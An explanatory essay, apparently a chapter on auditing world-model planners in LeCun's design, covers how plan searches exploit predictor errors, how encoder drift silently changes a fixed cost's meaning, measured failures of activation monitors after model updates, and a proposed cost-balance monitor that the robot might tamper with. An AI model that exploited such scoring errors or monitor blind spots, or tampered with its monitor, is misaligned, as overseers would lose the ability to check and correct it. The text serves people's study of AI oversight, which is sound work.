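A person reading the chosen plan's cost sees a low number whether the plan is good or the search has exploited an error. Tian and colleagues measured how well several scores separate the two cases. They examined plans from later rounds of the cross-entropy method, on problems it had already solved, and some of these plans still worked. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance level.

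| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The predicted cost is almost useless for identifying plans that will fail. The predicted final state doesn't help either, because the world model predicts a realistic one even for failing plans. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be.

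A second readout can help if its errors are independent of the ones the search selected for. Suppose engineers use such a readout to rescore the best-scoring of 1,000 hot-pan plans. The original score averages 3.18, but the new one averages 4.8 because the search did not select for the second readout's errors. But independence is hard to get because all readouts of the same forecast share the predictor's errors.

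Tian and colleagues get around this by checking the forecast against the plan's own actions. They train a small network on real recordings to estimate, from two consecutive latent states, how much movement the agent commanded between them. They then apply it to the predicted states. If a plan commands 10 units of movement but the network estimates only 5 from the forecast, the forecast is probably wrong. The world models in these tests forecast one state for every five actions, so the network estimates the total movement commanded over the five rather than the movement for each.

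Adding this mismatch to the cost as a penalty raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. With a penalty for disagreement among five predictors, success on Wall was 61%. The mismatch penalty brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost problems, and in several cases their success was lower. Tian and colleagues use the mismatch to steer the search. This is easier than judging a single finished plan, because the penalty only has to be larger on average for bad candidates.

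Once a check is part of the cost, the search can exploit the check's errors too. This may be why doubling the search to 60 rounds with the penalty in place lowered success on Wall from 76% to 65%. An auditor who wants a separate check on finished plans therefore needs at least one readout that is not part of the cost.

Engineers can also compare forecasts with what happens. In a simulator, they can execute the plan after every round, as Tian and colleagues did. About 50 problems are enough for a first estimate of how often a planner loses a good plan, but that estimate doesn't tell them whether the next plan on a real robot will be bad.

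On the robot, the comparison comes only after the action and depends on the sensors. If a hot pan looks the same on camera as a cool one, the encoder will produce roughly the state that the predictor forecast, and Cao and Bansal's error would stay close to zero even with the pan at full heat. A thermometer in the pan would show the mistake when the robot picked the pan up, in time to take the pan to the tap.

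## How much of the score comes from parts that keep learning

The score of a robot's plan may include costs that arise long after the plan ends, which the robot has neither measured nor simulated. In LeCun's design, the critic estimates these costs. The intrinsic cost stays fixed, but the critic keeps learning, and the encoder that supplies its inputs may keep learning too. An auditor who has approved the intrinsic cost still needs to know how much it determines the robot's choice of plan.

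### Costs beyond the end of the plan

Each extra planning step requires another run of the predictor and can add to its errors, so planners look only a limited number of steps ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner that uses a trained value function to score the last predicted state according to what is likely to happen after it.

Suppose LeCun's robot does the same. It faces an intrinsic cost of 1 at every step, forever, and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, so the total is 100. The hardwired terms score the first H steps, and a perfectly accurate critic scores everything after them:

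hardwired share = 1 − 0.99^H

critic's share = 0.99^H

| Steps planned | Hardwired terms | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 36.6% |

The hardwired terms and the parts that keep learning contribute equally to the score at about 69 steps. These figures are an illustration, not LeCun's own, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. With a discount of 0.9, the hardwired terms would supply 65% of the score at 10 steps. Their share would also be larger if most of the cost came early, for example from a burn at the third step.

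LeCun's formula adds the critic's estimate at every predicted state, whereas this one adds it only at the last. If each estimate covered all later costs at the same discount, every state would contribute 1 from the hardwired terms and 99 from the critic, so the hardwired share would be 1% regardless of the plan's length. If each estimate covered the intrinsic cost at only one later moment, the two parts would contribute equally.

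Only differences between plans affect the choice, so a part that makes up most of the score can still have little influence. If the critic gives every plan 90.4, the hardwired terms determine the choice. But a small difference in the critic's estimates can outweigh those terms. In the 10-step case, a plan with 20% more hardwired cost than another scores 1.9 points worse, and a critic's estimate 2.1% lower cancels this out. With 50 steps, the estimate would have to be 13% lower.

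### Training and checking the critic

LeCun proposes to train the critic on the robot's own records. During planning, the intrinsic cost module stores the time, the latent state and that state's intrinsic cost in memory. The critic later retrieves a state from time τ and the intrinsic cost recorded δ steps after it, and adjusts its parameters to reduce

(IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))²

Suppose the robot leaves a hot pan at the edge of the table, and 20 steps later a child touches it and the intrinsic cost rises to 5. The critic learns to predict a higher cost for states like the one where the pan was left at the edge. LeCun says more complex versions could predict a discounted sum of future costs or a distribution of them.

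The critic predicts a number that a written formula computes, so engineers can check its predictions without understanding its parameters. They can collect all the states for which it predicted a cost of about 2 and average the intrinsic costs that followed. If the average is 4, the critic's predictions for those states are too low. The check takes longer when the critic predicts a discounted sum. With a discount factor of 0.99, engineers have to wait about 230 steps to observe the costs that carry 90% of the sum's weight.

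Engineers also have to choose which records to check the critic against. In LeCun's design, the memory can hold states the world model predicted during planning as well as states the robot perceived. For a predicted state, the "later intrinsic cost" is also a prediction, so a critic could match these records closely and still share the world model's errors. Even a critic that matches every perceived outcome may be wrong about plans unlike any the robot has tried.

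The comparison doesn't show why the critic makes a forecast. The critic may give a high cost to the pan at the table's edge because of the edge, or because of the high chair that was beside the table whenever a child got burned. If the two always occurred together in the records, both explanations fit equally well. Engineers could narrow this down by training a separate part of the critic for each intrinsic term. LeCun's weighted sum allows this, although he doesn't specify it. The log would then show that the critic forecast a burn and not a flat battery, but not what in the latent state led to that forecast.

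LeCun also describes two uses of the critic that this check doesn't cover. The configurator can use it to make the agent pursue a subgoal, such as getting a nut onto a screw, with a trained network measuring how far the state is from that subgoal. An agent can also infer an objective from watching experts and store it as part of the critic. Neither score has to predict intrinsic cost, so engineers would need to test the first against the subgoal and the second against the experts' behaviour.

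### A fixed formula over changing coordinates

Byrnes asked how the intrinsic cost could be immutable if self-supervised learning keeps changing the latent variables it uses. A latent state with two coordinates shows the difficulty. At first, s₁ is the pan's heat and s₂ is the energy used, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cost is

cost = 3·s₁ + 0.5·s₂

Further training then swaps the coordinates, so that s₁ holds energy and s₂ holds heat. The predictor learns the new arrangement and forecasts as accurately as before.

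| Plan | Heat | Energy | Cost before the swap | Cost after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the pan now | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.05 |
| Cool it first | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.85 |

The robot used to cool the pan before carrying it, but now it carries the pan hot. Nobody has edited the formula, so comparing it with the approved version would reveal no change. Checking the critic's predictions against outcomes wouldn't help either, because the critic would learn to predict whatever the formula now computes, and could do so accurately.

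A gradual rotation would be harder to notice than a complete swap, which is an extreme case, and the training loss in Klindt and colleagues' setting would not prevent it. In this example, a rotation of 30° towards energy reduces the cost gap between the two plans from 2.2 to 1.1, but the robot still cools the pan. The choice flips at about 54°.

Even a squared distance to a goal image, which normally doesn't change when the latent space is rotated, would fail if engineers had stored the goal as a vector from the old encoder. The planner would then aim for the wrong state.

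### Measurements of drift

Most measurements of this problem come from language models. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested linear readouts that detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan fitted the readouts on two language models, froze the readouts, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the readouts again. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, readout, update, layer and training sample. The measure was AUC, the probability that a readout ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

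Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, did little harm. Depending on the type, 0.8% to 3.3% of readouts lost at least 0.05 AUC. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% lost that much, and about one in seven fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for a usable readout. Readouts for personal information had large losses in 57% of cases and those for refusals in only 8%, although some of the updates trained the models on refusals. An engineer therefore can't tell from the subject of the new training alone whether a readout still works.

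New readouts fitted to the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the same pattern in small language models, where readout performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Dingeto ran the same inputs through both versions of a model and fitted an affine map (a matrix and an offset) from the new vectors to the old ones. Fitting the map took about 7,000 pairs of vectors and no labels, and the map restored the readouts in all nine cases tested. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so drift can also stretch and mix the coordinates in ways that would distort distances.

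More encouragingly, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports in its title that readouts can keep working on a successor model without refitting. In *Represented but misread* (2026), readouts for a text's authorship changed little with further training when they used the model's state at positions within the text, but transferred only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. Drift thus depends on where in a network the readout is, and engineers need to measure it at the vector that the cost uses.

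*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures drift in a score, which is closer to the robot's case. The score is a function of vectors that encode a prompt and a response. Over 1,000 training steps, its variance was 0.002 when a frozen encoder supplied the vectors and 0.087 when they came from the model being trained, about 43 times as much. The paper also limits how far drift can move such a score:

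change in score ≤ L × (distance that the vector has moved)

L is the steepest slope of the scoring function. For the two-term kitchen cost, it is √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.04, which anyone can calculate from the weights. The gap between the plans is 2.2, so drift can't reverse the choice as long as each plan's state moves by less than 0.36. Engineers can estimate this movement by encoding the same images with the old and new encoders. Finding a useful value of L would be much harder for a cost with a billion parameters.

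Encoder drift could affect several parts of a planner at once. *VIGOR* (2026) describes a planning agent in which one encoder feeds the predictor, the value networks and the planner, and warns that drift in the encoder spreads through multi-step predictions. To limit this, it adds a penalty that keeps the encoding of a heavily altered image close to the encoding of a lightly altered version. The penalty makes the encoder more consistent across changes in appearance, but because both encodings come from the same encoder, its coordinates could still swap for both images at once.

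### Slower encoders and frozen ones

Leventov answered Byrnes that "immutable" can just mean learning very slowly, only as fast as engineers release new versions. He would also slow the world model's learning, so that the critic, the interpretability tools and people's own understanding could keep up with it. The higher levels of the world model might not change at all within a version. He suggested that they shouldn't change much over any five-year period, since he estimated that people in general would need at least that long to adjust to a new kind of mind.

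Slow learning gives overseers time to notice drift, but doesn't limit how large the drift can get. At one degree a month, the rotation in the kitchen example would flip the robot's choice after four and a half years, so someone still has to measure the drift and correct for it.

Keeping the encoder fixed between versions makes the robot less adaptable. If a family replaces its gas hob with an induction hob, the robot has to learn that a small light now means the hob is on, as a flame used to. If the encoder gives lit and unlit induction hobs the same vector, the robot can't learn this until the next version. *AdaJEPA* instead updates after every observed step.

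Researchers already slow or freeze encoders, usually to make training more stable. *JEDI* (2026) sets the encoder's learning rate at 0.3 times the prediction network's, partly to stop the latent states from collapsing. That is far from the pace Leventov has in mind. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) freezes an encoder's first three layers and lets the last one adapt to new environments. This preserves general visual features, but a cost would be computed from the last layer's output, whose coordinates can still change.

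Freezing the whole encoder keeps the coordinates fixed. The predictor can keep learning, because its target is always the vector that the same encoder produces from the next image. A robot with a frozen encoder could get better at forecasting how pans cool, but it could not learn to detect a detail that the encoder drops.

Engineers who want the encoder to keep learning could instead correct its output before computing the cost. With Dingeto's method, they would keep a copy of the old encoder, fit a map M from new vectors to old ones, and compute C(M(s)). In the swap example, M swaps the coordinates back. The approved weights then keep their meaning, but M is one more fitted part that needs testing after every update, and it can't restore information that the new encoder has lost.

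Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, avoids fitting a map by representing each input by its similarity to a set of reference examples, measured by the angle between vectors. Suppose one reference example is a photograph of a very hot pan, which encodes to (1, 0). Its similarity is 0.98 to the state in which the robot carries the pan now and 0.16 to the state in which the robot cools the pan first. After the swap, the photograph encodes to (0, 1) and both similarities stay the same. The method relies on the change preserving angles, as a rotation or an even rescaling does. Dingeto's result suggests that the method would handle only part of the drift.

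Another approach is to train the encoder to keep certain quantities readable. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) penalizes a world model during training when linear readouts get chosen variables wrong. This made the player's height, speed and rotation angle in a video game easier to recover. Dingeto did something similar for chosen words in a language model, then continued training without the penalty. The average AUC of newly fitted readouts fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps, and after 2,000 steps it was close to that of a model that had never had the penalty. Refitting the readouts did not prevent this drop because the information itself had become harder to read. Applying the penalty at every tenth step kept the AUC between 0.85 and 0.90.

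In these experiments, the readouts learned together with the network. To make the cost immutable, engineers would instead have to freeze hot(s) and train only the encoder, using labelled images to keep hot(s) accurate. This is safer than training the encoder on the cost's own gradient, because training on labels rewards accurate heat readings rather than low ones. But someone has to keep supplying labels, including for hobs introduced after the robot was built.

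### Weights that change with the task

The configurator can change the decision much faster than training can. LeCun suggests that its most important function may be to set subgoals and configure the cost for them. In the 10-step example, doubling the critic's weight would cut the hardwired share from 9.6% to 5%, while multiplying the hardwired weights by ten would raise it to 51%. To protect a guardrail term, engineers would have to limit the ratios between the weights, not just set a minimum for the guardrail's own weight, because multiplying every other weight by ten has the same effect on the ranking as dividing the guardrail's weight by ten.

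A temporary change in the weights can also have lasting effects through the critic. LeCun's records contain a single intrinsic cost for each state, calculated with the weights at the time. Suppose the configurator lowers the weight on heat from 3 to 0.3 while the robot works in an empty kitchen. A state with a heat of 0.9 is then stored with a heat cost of 0.27 instead of 2.7. If half of the records come from each setting, a critic that can't tell them apart learns the average, about 1.5. When the weight returns to 3, the critic predicts little more than half of the true cost. Engineers could prevent this by storing each term unweighted, training the critic to predict the terms separately, and then applying the current weights.

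The configurator could change the cost's inputs by priming perception, even if the encoder's weights are frozen. LeCun suggests that this priming could work by adding extra tokens to the input of a transformer, a network that processes sequences of tokens. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studied a comparable change in language models adapted through their prompts. A readout fitted under the original prompt scored 0.77 to 0.83 on states produced with that prompt and 0.16 to 0.73 on states produced after the adaptation. Anyone who freezes an encoder to protect a cost therefore also has to stop the configurator from changing how the encoder represents a scene, or test the readouts under every configuration.

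In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov proposes an "Altruism Controller" to monitor the balance between cost terms. It would keep statistics on how much of a plan's cost normally comes from social terms, such as people's happiness, and how much from practical ones, such as battery charge. The normal balance depends on the situation. Saving power may dominate the plan for a single arm movement, while people's happiness should matter more in the plan for a whole day. If practical terms dominated more than usual for the context, the monitor would make the robot reconsider the plan at a higher level or have the configurator adjust the module that proposes actions.

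The monitor would compare weighted contributions, so it could detect a guardrail term whose weight had fallen near zero. But it might learn what counts as normal from the robot's own history, and Leventov accepts that it could fail unexpectedly or the robot could tamper with it. He later called the approach unprincipled because ethical reasoning doesn't divide neatly into social and practical costs.
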